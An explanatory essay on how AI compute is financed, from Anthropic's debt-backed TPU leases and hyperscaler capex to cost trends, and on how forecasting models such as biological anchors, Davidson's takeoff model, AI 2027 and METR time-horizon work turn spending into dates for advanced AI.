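Anthropic doesn't have to pay up front for all the machines it uses, because lenders will buy them in exchange for a share of the rent it will pay later. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt from investors for Anthropic's computing. When Anthropic announced its plan for this computing in November 2025, its revenue was less than $9 billion a year, and investors arranged much of the debt before that revenue rose sharply.

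The largest deal provides $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of TPUs. A company set up for the deal borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the loans. Broadcom, which benefits when customers install more TPUs, has agreed to cover most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying.

| Part of the debt | Amount | Broadcom's support | Interest rate |
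|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | Yes | 1 percentage point above US Treasury bonds |
| A2 | $24 billion | Yes | 5.75% |
| B | $4.5 billion | No | 8.5% |

Lenders to part B asked for an extra 2.75 percentage points. Part B also gets repaid last, so Broadcom's support is worth at most that much. The other $15.2 billion is for five data centers with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. Google supports the rent on those, though lenders to one of them, Lake Mariner, still get 7.75%.

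Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing growth. Anthropic's sale of shares in November strengthens that conclusion. The company received about $91.6 billion from the public offering and another $26.0 billion from a private sale to seven companies, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft (Anthropic, 2026). It already had $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's count. The total, about $249 billion before fees, would cover its commitments for the next 12 months three and a half times over, or 55% of everything due by the end of 2030.

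The evidence is weaker for later years because suppliers back so much of the borrowing. Broadcom and the lenders want to extend the same arrangement to more than 20 gigawatts of computing by 2028, which would take about $700 billion of debt at the first deal's price. The first deal caps Broadcom's possible losses at $29 billion, but they could approach $580 billion if it backed the same share of the larger debt. Some of Anthropic's other funding might also not arrive when the company needs it most. Google has offered up to $20 billion more, partly dependent on revenue targets, and Zinner notes that Google can defer that money if Anthropic misses them.

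The hyperscalers are running short of spare cash too. In June 2026, Epoch AI compared capex at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their operating cash flow, the money their businesses bring in before any investment. Capex was growing 70% a year and cash flow 23%. At those rates, capex would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle's capex had already done so and Amazon's was about to, while Microsoft's wouldn't until 2028. The third-quarter estimate can move by about a quarter either way, depending on where the trend starts and whether it allows for seasonal changes.

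If capex and cash flow keep growing at their current rates, the five companies will need outside money or savings to cover 28% of their capex one year after capex passes cash flow, and 48% after two years. The Decoder reports that Alphabet has already raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon has sold bonds. All five were still profitable in June because accountants spread the cost of a data center over its life, which gives lenders a reason to keep lending for now.

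Some of Anthropic's funding is also circular. The buyers in its $26 billion private sale included companies that sell it computing or make the chips it uses. Amazon, another supplier, has offered up to $15 billion more, which Zinner reports becomes available as Anthropic reaches computing-capacity milestones. If Anthropic's revenue fell short of expectations, its suppliers could lose both sales and money on their Anthropic shares. Google and Broadcom might also have to pay Anthropic's lenders.

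A lack of capital may already limit smaller companies. The Information, introducing a panel of executives from the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, called capital the main bottleneck in building AI data centers. Such companies don't have Google's cash, and most don't have a guarantee from Google either. This is compatible with Epoch AI's finding about Anthropic, and it suggests that a shortage of money would concentrate computing in fewer companies before it slowed the leading developers.

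### Why each dollar may buy less extra computation

Even if spending keeps growing, FLOP per dollar may improve more slowly than the recent trend of 49% a year. One reason is that high-bandwidth memory, which holds a model's parameters next to the processor, makes up a growing share of AI chips' component costs. Epoch AI finds that this share is now 63%, up from 52% in early 2024.

Cheaper processors therefore help less than they used to. Halving the cost of everything except memory would cut component costs by 18.5%, compared with 24% in early 2024. The effect on prices is uncertain, because chips sell for much more than their components cost and a seller could accept a lower profit. Extra memory also helps a chip run large models without adding FLOP, so FLOP per dollar understates what the buyer gets.

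Higher interest rates would raise the cost of chips less than the cost of buildings. Repaying $1 billion of chips over five years costs $236 million a year at 5.75% interest and $254 million at 8.5%, or 8% more. For a building financed over 20 years, the same change in rates raises the annual payment by 24%. Since most of the money goes to short-lived equipment, higher rates would reduce FLOP per dollar only modestly and do much less damage than a refusal to lend.

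By May 2026, the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year. Epoch AI thinks the most likely cause is purchases by OpenAI and Anthropic. It also estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while supply was growing only three- to fourfold. At the new price, a dollar spent renting the same chips buys 23% less computation. If newer chips offer 30% to 49% more computation per dollar and their rents also rose 30%, a developer's total gain in computation per dollar for the year is between zero and 15%. Long contracts at earlier prices protect a developer from the increase until it needs more capacity than it ordered.

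The effect on a forecast depends on whether rents keep rising. If they stay 30% higher but rise no further, the developer loses about eight months of improvement at the old rate of 49% a year, and FLOP per dollar then grows at that rate again. If rents rose 30% every year, FLOP per dollar would grow at most 15% a year, and after four years the same budget would buy about a third as much computation as it would have under the old trend.

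## Models that turn spending projections into dates for advanced AI

To turn a spending projection into a date, a forecaster also needs to estimate how much computation advanced AI will take. The earliest of the well-known models compares that estimate with how much computation a developer can afford each year. In later models, AI systems earn money and do research before advanced AI arrives, so spending responds to progress as well as causing it.

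### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) estimates when a developer will be able to afford to train a "transformative model", one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra warned that many of the inputs were still changing, but the report became the main reference for forecasts of this kind.

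Cotra estimates the computation needed by treating the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asking how much computation it took to produce one. The report gives six answers, called anchors. The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32. The evolution anchor is the computation performed by every nervous system since the first neurons, assuming that the average ancestor had the processing power of a nematode worm. The genome anchor is based on a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

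The other three anchors have most of the weight. They assume that the model does about as much computation per second of experience as the brain, and they use scaling laws to estimate how much training it needs. They differ in horizon length, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. Feedback on a true-or-false question comes within seconds, but feedback on a business strategy might take years. Short horizons run from one second to 17 minutes, medium ones from 17 minutes to 12 days, and long ones from 12 days to 32 years. Training compute rises in proportion to the horizon length, which Epoch AI's summary of the report gives as the largest source of uncertainty.

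Cotra estimates the effective compute a developer could afford each year by projecting spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic progress separately. The spending projection starts at $1 billion for the largest training run in 2025 and rises to $100 billion by 2040, based on what a company would risk on a transformative model. Hadshar quotes the reasoning in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Large technology companies had $50 billion to $100 billion in cash and market values near $1 trillion, and might borrow 10% to 50% of their market value, so by 2040 a company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on such a project. The final run would account for only part of that spending, because salaries, data and smaller experiments would bring the total cost to between 2 and 10 times the cost of the run.

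After that, spending levels off at 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, which grows 3% a year. Cotra chose this cap by looking at the Manhattan Project, which cost about 1.7% of a year's GDP over five years, and the Apollo program, which cost about 3.6% over its four peak years. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* puts the same threshold at $233 billion, based on American GDP in 2021.

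Summaries of the report differ on how fast spending grows. Epoch AI gives a doubling time of two years, and Hadshar gives 2.5. Growth from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years is a doubling every 2.3 years on average. The difference may come from the cap, since spending that doubles every two years at first and slows as it nears the cap would have a longer average doubling time.

Cotra assumes that a dollar buys 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025 and that this amount doubles every 2.5 years, leveling off after roughly a millionfold improvement. In 2022, Cotra raised the 2025 figure to 3.8 × 10^18 because newer chips were 2 to 3 times more powerful per dollar, large buyers paid 2 to 3 times less than the public rental price, and utilization had risen from a third to about a half. Together, these corrections imply a 6- to 14-fold increase, consistent with the 9.5-fold revision.

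Algorithmic progress was the part of the forecast Cotra had researched least. Hernandez and Brown had found that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of image recognition halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving, every 2 to 3.5 years depending on the anchor, because researchers can optimize directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative model that nobody has built. The report also caps the total gain, with limits ranging from 100-fold for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors to 100,000-fold for the evolution anchor.

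### One year worked out by hand

In 2040, with the original 2020 inputs, the largest run costs $100 billion. FLOP per dollar has doubled six times since 2025, to 2.6 × 10^19. The run therefore has

$10^11 × 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP per dollar = 2.6 × 10^30 FLOP

The final step adjusts for better algorithms. For the medium-horizon anchor, the computation needed halves every two years. After 15 years, or 7.5 halvings, each FLOP achieves as much as 181 FLOP with the old algorithms, so the run is equivalent to 4.6 × 10^32 FLOP. The table shows the same adjustment for every anchor, with algorithmic gains counted from 2025. The weights and the amounts of computation needed come from Epoch AI's summary.

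| Anchor | Weight | Median FLOP needed with 2020 algorithms | Affordable equivalent in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10^28 | 5 × 10^31 |
| Short horizon | 15% | 10^32 | 8 × 10^31 |
| Genome | 10% | 10^33 | 8 × 10^31 |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | 5 × 10^32 |
| Long horizon | 20% | 10^37 | 5 × 10^32 |
| Evolution | 10% | 10^41 | 5 × 10^32 |

The lifetime requirement is affordable 5,000 times over, and the short-horizon one nearly so. The medium-horizon requirement is still 65 times too expensive. Each anchor is a probability distribution around its median, so Cotra's model calculates the chance that the true requirement is below the affordable amount and averages those chances:

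probability for the year = sum of (anchor's weight × chance that its requirement is affordable)

The remaining 10% of the weight covers the possibility that every anchor is too low.

In the model, FLOP per dollar has grown another 16-fold by 2050, and spending is near its cap of about $500 billion. For the medium-horizon anchor, algorithms have also reached their limit of a 1,000-fold gain. Together, these make the training run equivalent to 2 × 10^35 FLOP, about seven times the median requirement for that anchor. The model's probability therefore rises from about 8% in 2030 to 46% in 2050. In 2020, Cotra gave 2050 as her overall median, and two years later she moved it to 2040.

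Cotra compares only the price of the final training run with the requirement. Experiments, staff and data are included once, as a rough allowance in the spending path. Under that allowance, a $500 billion project would pay for a final run priced between $50 billion and $250 billion. The model omits both the cost of serving customers and the income from them, so nothing AI achieves before 2040 changes developers' projected spending.

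### Takeoff speeds

Tom Davidson's 2023 report, written, like Cotra's, for Open Philanthropy, adds that missing feedback. It estimates how long AI will take to go from automating 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to automating all of them. AI can "readily" automate a task if doing so would be profitable and organizations could adapt their work within a year. There must also be enough computing power to run an AI in place of every person doing the task.

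Davidson's effective FLOP gap is the ratio between the effective compute needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task and the amount needed for AI that can do 20% of them. His best guess is 10,000, but he thinks anything from 10 to 100 million is plausible. One piece of evidence for a small gap is that human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, and tripling a model's size takes about ten times more training compute. The gap could be large because computers may be much better at some tasks than at others, and could automate a fifth of the economy long before they could do the rest.

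The speed of crossing the gap again depends on spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithms, which Davidson calls software. A simple version of the model includes only human investment, not help from AI. Effective compute at first grows fivefold a year (0.7 powers of ten), as developers devote a larger fraction of the world's chips to the largest run. Once that fraction can't rise further, growth falls to 2.5-fold a year (0.4 powers of ten). The average is about 0.5 powers of ten a year, so crossing a gap of four powers of ten takes eight years. If growth slowed suddenly rather than gradually, the faster phase would last less than three of those years.

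The full model replaces the fixed growth rates with responses to spending. For software and hardware, it uses semi-endogenous growth models, in which more research produces faster progress but each improvement is harder to find than the last. A standard form is

growth rate of software = k × (research effort)^a ÷ (software level)^b

where k, a and b are constants. With constant research effort, progress slows down. In Cotra's model, chips keep getting cheaper on schedule even if the industry stops increasing its research budget. In Davidson's, a slowdown in hardware research also slows the fall in prices.

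Partial automation raises research effort in two ways, the first of which is by increasing funding. AI that could do a fifth of cognitive work would be worth about $10 trillion a year, since world output was about $100 trillion and roughly half of it went to labor. Davidson estimated that annual spending at the time was about $100 billion on hardware research and $20 billion on AI software research, so even a small share of the new income could multiply both. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* describe this as a loop in which better AI automates more tasks and attracts more investment, which leads to better AI.

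AI can also do some of the research itself. If it takes over 20% of research tasks, people can concentrate on the other 80%, and the work goes 1.25 times as fast. Davidson estimates a speedup of 1.3 times, and 1.8 times when AI does 40% of the tasks. The tasks that still need people limit the speedup, so it becomes large only when few of them remain.

| Version of the model | Time from 20% to 100% automation |
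|---|---|
| Simple version, human investment only | 8 years |
| Full model, human investment only | 12 years |
| Full model with AI automation | 5 years |
| Median when inputs vary | 3 years |

The time in the second row is longer than in the first because the full model includes more obstacles to investment. Automation then cuts the time by more than half. The last row comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the model many times with inputs drawn from probability distributions. Its median gap is about 2,000 rather than 10,000 because a very large gap isn't possible when the total requirement is small. One run in ten takes less than 0.8 years, and one in ten takes more than 12.5 years.

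Most of the simulated runs under a year depend on a sudden increase in the fraction of the world's chips used for one training run. This assumes a developer could divert chips from customers and other projects, or outbid the companies using them. Final training runs use only a small part of a developer's compute today, so developers have room to make this shift, but diverting chips from customers would reduce the income that pays for the chips.

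Davidson's model gives a median date of 2043 for full automation of cognitive work, ten years earlier than the 2053 he reports for biological anchors. Both use the same distribution for the compute required. The earlier date comes from a higher limit on training spending, faster progress through automation, and the option of making up for weaker training with a lot of computation at run time. Davidson's model leaves out data, training environments and delays in deployment. His personal estimate allows for some of these, with a 10% chance that the transition takes more than 20 years.

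### Dividing one company's compute

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* starts with factories instead of willingness to spend. It estimates how many chips manufacturers can produce and assumes that the world's AI computing power grows 2.25-fold a year through 2027. The leading developer's share grows about 1.5-fold a year, so its computing power grows

2.25 × 1.5 = 3.4 times a year

The forecast then derives spending growth of 2.4 times a year by dividing 3.4 by the yearly improvement in FLOP per dollar. The text gives that improvement as 1.4 in one place and 1.5 in another, but only 1.4 produces the stated result.

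The two spending tables don't quite match either. One has the company spending $12.5 billion on compute in 2025, $30 billion in 2026 and $120 billion over the four quarters of 2027. The other has $16 billion, $40 billion and $100 billion for the same years. The second table also projects revenue of $14 billion in 2025, $45 billion in 2026 and $140 billion in 2027, so revenue exceeds compute spending from 2026 on. The projected revenue makes the spending plausible, but no equation connects the two.

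The forecast's most distinctive feature is its breakdown of how the company uses its chips. The last column converts the late-2027 shares into H100-equivalents, out of a total of 15 million.

| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Late 2027 | Chips in late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% | 3.0 million |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 22% | 3.3 million |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% | 5.3 million |
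| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% | 0.9 million |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 13% | 2.0 million |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 2% | 4% | 0.6 million |

These shares help determine the size of each training run. The scenario's fictional company trains a model called Agent-1 from July 2025 to February 2026, when the world has 18 million H100-equivalents. The company has 9% of them and uses 40% of its share, or 648,000 H100-equivalents, for training. At 10^15 FLOP a second each and 30% utilization, they perform about 4 × 10^27 FLOP in eight months, which matches the forecast's figure for Agent-1. If the run used a tenth of the company's chips instead, closer to what Denain and Wu found for final runs, it would have a quarter as much compute.

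The scenario shifts compute toward experiments because AI systems come to do most of the research work. The company then has plenty of ideas and programming capacity but too few chips to test the ideas. It uses only 6% of its compute to run AI researchers, since running more would leave less for their experiments. It also delays the release of its best models and uses them internally, so customers' share falls to 13%. The number of chips serving customers still grows more than 20-fold from 2024, because the total grows 60-fold.

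AI 2027 calls this part of the forecast a "best guess". Its 2024 figures are already hard to reconcile with evidence from OpenAI's accounts, which suggests that experiments took more than half of the company's compute that year. The disagreement may be partly over definitions, since a large failed run could count as training or as an experiment.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, the organization behind AI 2027, released the AI Futures Model, which connects the budget to research progress through equations. The model has this structure:

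coding labor and experiment compute → experiments completed

experiments completed × research judgment → better algorithms

better algorithms × training compute → effective compute

Coding labor comes from people and AI systems, and the AI systems need compute to run. Adding programmers helps less and less if the number of chips for experiments stays the same. Research judgment, the ability to choose experiments worth running, also improves as AI models do. The forecasting model links effective compute to capability mainly through METR's time horizons, then estimates when AI can automate coding and later the rest of AI research. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, reports the team's guess that serious self-improvement needs a horizon of a few weeks to a few months.

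The AI Futures Model still treats spending as an assumption. Its users supply a path for future compute, and on the default path growth slows as investment and chip production become harder to expand. The model adds an account of what faster research requires. To double its algorithmic progress, a developer needs more experiments or better judgment, not just more copies of the same AI programmer.

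### Investment as a choice

*GATE* doesn't assume a spending path at all. It describes an economy in which a planner chooses each year how much to consume and how much to invest. The planner maximizes total welfare:

welfare = sum over all years of (discount factor)^year × utility of consumption in that year

The discount factor is slightly below one, so consumption next year counts a little less than consumption now. Utility rises with consumption, but an extra dollar adds less in a rich society than in a poor one. The economy can invest what it doesn't consume in ordinary capital, AI chips, or research on hardware and software. Chips can train better models or run existing ones. As effective compute grows, AI can do more of the tasks in the economy, which raises output and leaves more to invest.

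With its default settings, *GATE* predicts much more investment in AI than companies were making when it came out in 2025. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that spending an extra $1 trillion a year for five years would let AI do a fifth of cognitive work two years sooner. Using Davidson's figure of $10 trillion a year for the value of that work, society would gain $20 trillion from the $5 trillion investment. The model's planner would make that investment even after discounting. A company that expected to capture a tenth of the gain would receive only $2 trillion, so it would not invest.

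The planner also knows in advance how much computation automation requires, while real investors have to invest without knowing. *GATE*'s developers therefore present it as a tool for exploring scenarios, and the size of its investment boom isn't a forecast of next year's capex. The model uses adjustment costs to represent limits on how fast the economy can expand its stock of chips, and these keep investment from jumping even higher. Regulation and disputes over who benefits could slow investment further, but the basic model leaves them out.

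The result is more useful for testing other forecasts. A forecaster who expects full automation within a few years but expects investment to level off soon has to explain why investors would pass up such large returns. Investors might doubt the forecast, lack the money or expect competitors to take the profits.

### What each model pays for

| Model | Is spending assumed or derived? | Which costs does it count? | Does serving use the same budget? | Do AI researchers cost compute? |
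|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Assumed, up to 1% of GDP | The final run, with an allowance for the rest of the project | No | It has no AI researchers |
| Takeoff speeds | Partly derived, rising with automation | Training, hardware research and software research | It uses the same world stock of chips | Yes |
| AI 2027 compute forecast | Assumed, with projected revenue as support | All of one company's compute, by use | Yes, 33% falling to 13% | Yes, 1% rising to 6% |
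| AI Futures Model | Assumed | Training, experiments and AI programmers | No, it covers research inputs | Yes |
| *GATE* | Derived from what maximizes welfare | Chips, hardware and software research, and ordinary capital | Yes, training and serving compete for chips | Indirectly, through research spending |

*GATE* derives spending from assumptions about preferences, returns and foresight instead of assuming a budget. Deriving spending doesn't necessarily make a model more realistic, and these assumptions are harder to check against a company's accounts than a budget is. The AI 2027 forecast makes cruder assumptions, but anyone can compare its figure for 2026 compute spending with what a leading developer paid.

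### Whether the models only restate growth rates

The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's elaborate report was really a wrapper around the assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper. If computation grows exponentially for long enough, it eventually reaches any requirement, however large. Without the probability distributions, each of these forecasts resembles

years to wait = log(compute needed ÷ compute affordable now) ÷ log(yearly growth)

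In Cotra's model, a developer can afford 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, and the medium-horizon anchor requires 3 × 10^34 FLOP. Cotra's rates for spending, prices and algorithms combine to give growth of at most 2.6 times a year, which would close the gap in about 19 years if no cap applied. Astral Codex Ten takes a combined rate of 10.7 times a year from more recent data, which would close it in less than eight years. Making the requirement ten times larger adds only 2.4 years at the slower rate and one year at the faster rate.

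Astral Codex Ten replies that a model can depend on an assumption without merely repeating it. Cotra's calculation converts growth rates into a date, and few people could have guessed the date from the rates alone. This is a fair defense of the arithmetic, but the forecast can be only as accurate as the rates. Algorithmic progress, which Cotra had spent the least time on, turned out to be the largest source of error.

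A 2022 test shows how much the dates from Cotra's model depend on its inputs. The Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, about several quantities in the model. They expected spending on the largest run to double every 8.4 years and chip prices to halve every 4.1 years. Hadshar put their answers into the model, keeping Cotra's estimates of the compute needed, and the median date moved from 2050 to about 2090. Spending growth made the largest difference. The model with these inputs gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, while the superforecasters gave 3.75%. They used a definition based on economic growth above 15% in a year, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many of them rejected the model's structure or its estimate of the compute needed.

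John Crox updated Davidson's model in 2025, and Astral Codex Ten reports that the new growth figures moved its date for full automation to 2030. Crox also lowered the estimate of the compute required, which mattered at least as much as the faster growth. He judged that AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which implied that full automation needed about 2 × 10^32 FLOP instead of 10^36. Starting from the interactive model's date of 2040, the faster growth alone moved the date to late 2034, and the lower requirement alone moved it to 2032.

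### Other structural objections

The anchors are easy to criticize, since it isn't obvious that the nervous systems of ancient worms are relevant to data centers. Astral Codex Ten replies that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out. Keeping only the most plausible anchor, based on the human brain with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the results. The forecast is therefore robust to dropping the strangest anchors, but it remains vulnerable to a mistake about the brain that affects several anchors at once.

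Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, expected AI to arrive early, either because existing methods would work sooner than Cotra thought or because researchers would find a new kind of AI before the old methods reached Cotra's requirements. A steady rate of algorithmic progress can't represent such a discovery. Astral Codex Ten counters that no such break had occurred by 2026 and that progress had mostly followed measurable trends. Yudkowsky's other possibility, that existing methods would work sooner, now looks much closer to what happened.

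Marius Hobbhahn, of the safety organization Apollo Research, criticized Cotra's model for using single values for the growth of computing power and algorithmic efficiency. The model uses a wide distribution for the compute required but one fixed path for the compute that is affordable, so its final probabilities look more certain than they should. Davidson's simulation partly fixes this by varying many inputs together, but its results can still be too certain if every simulated path leaves out the same obstacle.

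Forecasts that include revenue are at greater risk of circular reasoning. In AI 2027, spending rises because AI earns more, and AI earns more because spending has made it more capable. Such a loop can exist in reality, and Davidson's model and *GATE* represent it with equations. But when a forecaster sets both revenue and spending by hand, the revenue figures aren't independent evidence for the spending figures. The *Compute Forecast* acknowledges that its allocation and revenue estimates depend much more on the scenario's rapid progress than its chip production estimates do.

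The models also treat compute as the main thing a developer has to buy. A transformative AI system might also need years of real-world feedback or millions of carefully designed practice tasks, and money can't always shorten that work. Defenders of Cotra's approach reply that compute is the bottleneck, because a company willing to spend billions on it can usually afford researchers and data too, and the allowance of 2 to 10 times the final run covers them. This holds when developers can buy the missing input at a price that grows no faster than compute. If the price grows faster, or the input takes time that money can't shorten, the system will arrive later than the date at which the final run becomes affordable.

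## Testing whether capability grows in step with compute

A forecaster who knows how much compute a developer can afford must still estimate how much capability that compute will add. Cotra did this by comparing models with the brain. Whitfill and colleagues instead estimated the relationship from data, using METR's time horizon to measure capability. They conclude that horizons grow in proportion to research compute, so if a developer's compute grows half as fast, its models' horizons also grow half as fast.

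### Why growth would be proportional

The argument starts from the equation Y = F(A × C), in which the 50% time horizon Y is some function F of effective compute, that is, of algorithmic efficiency A times training compute C. Better algorithms come from experiments, and each improvement makes the next one harder to find:

growth rate of A = k × E^λ ÷ A^β

E is experiment compute, and k, λ and β are positive constants. The equation has the same form as Davidson's model, except that research effort consists only of experiment compute. If E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. Whitfill and colleagues expect A's growth to get close to this level within months.

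From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months, and research compute also seems to have grown at a constant rate. Both can hold under these equations only if F is a power law, meaning that each doubling of effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor. If final training runs and experiments also keep constant shares of research compute, then

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

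Growth rates here are measured in logarithms, so half of fourfold annual growth is twofold. The constant γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at 0.454, which means that ten times the training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. The λ/β term adds the algorithmic progress that extra experiments produce. One estimate of this term for OpenAI is about 0.95, which makes the whole multiplier 0.89. Horizons should then grow almost as fast as research compute, as OpenAI's did between 2018 and 2025.

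That match is weak evidence of a causal link, because any two quantities that grow exponentially look proportional. The forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* plotted METR's horizons against training compute and found that a model's release date predicted its horizon better than its compute did. The fivefold figure in the title also includes the effect of better algorithms, because newer models have those as well as more compute. When the data was limited to the four GPT models, the factor was 3.2.

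### The test on Llama and Qwen

To isolate the effect of compute, Whitfill and colleagues needed models that shared their algorithms but differed in size. They chose two open families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They inferred horizons from benchmark scores for Qwen, and ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. They then fitted a single slope to all 30 data points:

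log horizon = constant for each family and benchmark + γ × log training compute

The shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation that the constants left over (an R-squared of 0.906). The points leveled off somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which gave larger models less text per parameter. To correct for this, the researchers replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same prediction error, which raised R-squared to 0.949.

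The data spans about four orders of magnitude in training compute, but there is less evidence than the count of 30 points suggests, because the same few models appear on several benchmarks. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive. A curve that lets γ fall as compute rises fits even better, with an R-squared of 0.972.

The time horizon may also be a flawed unit. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If many of the Llama and Qwen models have horizons between 2 and 30 minutes, the estimate of γ is too high for longer tasks.

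In the same framework, any growth in horizons that training compute doesn't explain must come from algorithmic progress (A). Whitfill and colleagues estimate this progress at 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

### The forecast under OpenAI's spending plan

To forecast horizons, the researchers scale their past growth by the change in compute growth:

future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

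For future compute, they used OpenAI's own spending projections through 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025, and assumed that growth would continue at its 2029–2030 rate after that. Under these projections, compute growth stays near its old trend until about 2028 and then slows.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week horizon at 50% reliability | 2 years |
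| One-month horizon at 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month horizon at 80% reliability | 7 years |
| One-week horizon at 50% reliability, if γ falls as compute rises | 7 years |

Delays are longer at higher reliability because a model's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon. It therefore has more doublings left when the slowdown begins, and more of its growth happens at the slower rate. Suppose horizons double every 7 months for three years and every 14 months after that. A milestone six doublings away arrives after 48 months instead of 42, a delay of 6 months. A milestone nine doublings away arrives after 90 months instead of 63, a delay of 27 months.

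The forecast also relies on several guesses about costs. The figures for OpenAI's early spending come from the tax filings it published as a nonprofit, and the later figures come from Epoch AI. Whitfill and colleagues converted the dollars to FLOP by running the method of Cottier and colleagues in reverse, which meant guessing which chips OpenAI used, what it paid for them and how fully it used them. If a guess is off by the same factor every year, the error cancels out because the forecast uses only growth rates.

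They also assumed that OpenAI spent nothing on inference in 2018 and 2022. This is doubtful for 2022, when OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3. If serving took a quarter of its compute that year, the estimate of research compute is a third too high. But one point near the middle of an eight-year series has little effect on the slope.

The assumption that FLOP per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate matters more. If spending growth falls from 3-fold to 1.3-fold a year, the horizon's doubling time lengthens from 7 months to 20 when FLOP per dollar improves 1.2-fold a year, but only to 16 when it improves 1.5-fold.

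Errors in the measured horizons would also shift the forecast dates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied METR's estimates of how long people take on its tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. That would shift a milestone's forecast date by about eight months at the old pace, and by twice as much if growth had halved.

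### When research needs less compute

The proportional rule depends on final runs keeping their share of research compute, but evidence from company accounts suggests this share may be shrinking. Suppose research compute triples in a year but final runs, which start at a tenth of the total, only double. With λ/β at 0.95, horizons would then grow about 17% more slowly than the rule predicts.

A more basic objection is that researchers and AI systems also contribute to algorithmic progress, but Whitfill and colleagues leave labor out of their main model. This omission rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI sustains accelerating progress by improving its own software on a fixed stock of chips. In an appendix, they add OpenAI's staff, which grew 1.6-fold a year, and find that halving compute growth then slows horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

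That small correction applies only to human staff. If AI systems increased research labor tenfold a year while compute tripled, the same equation would give a slowdown of about 25%. AI labor also uses chips, so a compute slowdown would reduce the growth of AI labor.

A pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) provides some direct evidence that better models save researchers' time. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. Those using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot doesn't show whether the Fable 5 users also needed less computation for experiments.

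Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured that more directly in *TasteVal*. They gave AI models eight open-ended research problems, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the baseline.

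Claude Opus 5.5 used experiment compute 2.3 times as efficiently as that baseline (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), and each attempt cost about a thirtieth as much. An efficiency of 2 means reaching a given score in half the chip time. For the best models at each date, this efficiency had doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

In the equation for algorithmic progress, doubling this efficiency has the same effect as doubling E. If the efficiency doubles every three months, it grows 16-fold a year, far faster than any developer's spending. Most of the past improvement shouldn't count, though, because developers could rely on human experts until models overtook them.

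The quality of the final results improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months without accelerating. The two measures can diverge when returns diminish. If an expert's score barely improves in the last 20 hours, a slightly better researcher may reach the same score in half the time without getting much further by the end. The tasks also gave quick, clear feedback, unlike much research. Jaffe and Sherburn tried putting their trend into the AI Futures Model anyway, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

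The disagreement about research labor matters most if compute stops growing. In the proportional model, algorithms and horizons then keep improving, but at a growth rate that falls toward zero. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the same situation differently:

pace of progress = research productivity × (research compute)^ε

With ε set at one half, quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress. But research productivity rises as AI becomes more capable, instead of falling as improvements get harder to find, so progress accelerates even with a fixed stock of chips. The value of ε is an assumption, and developers have not stopped adding compute for long enough to test either equation.

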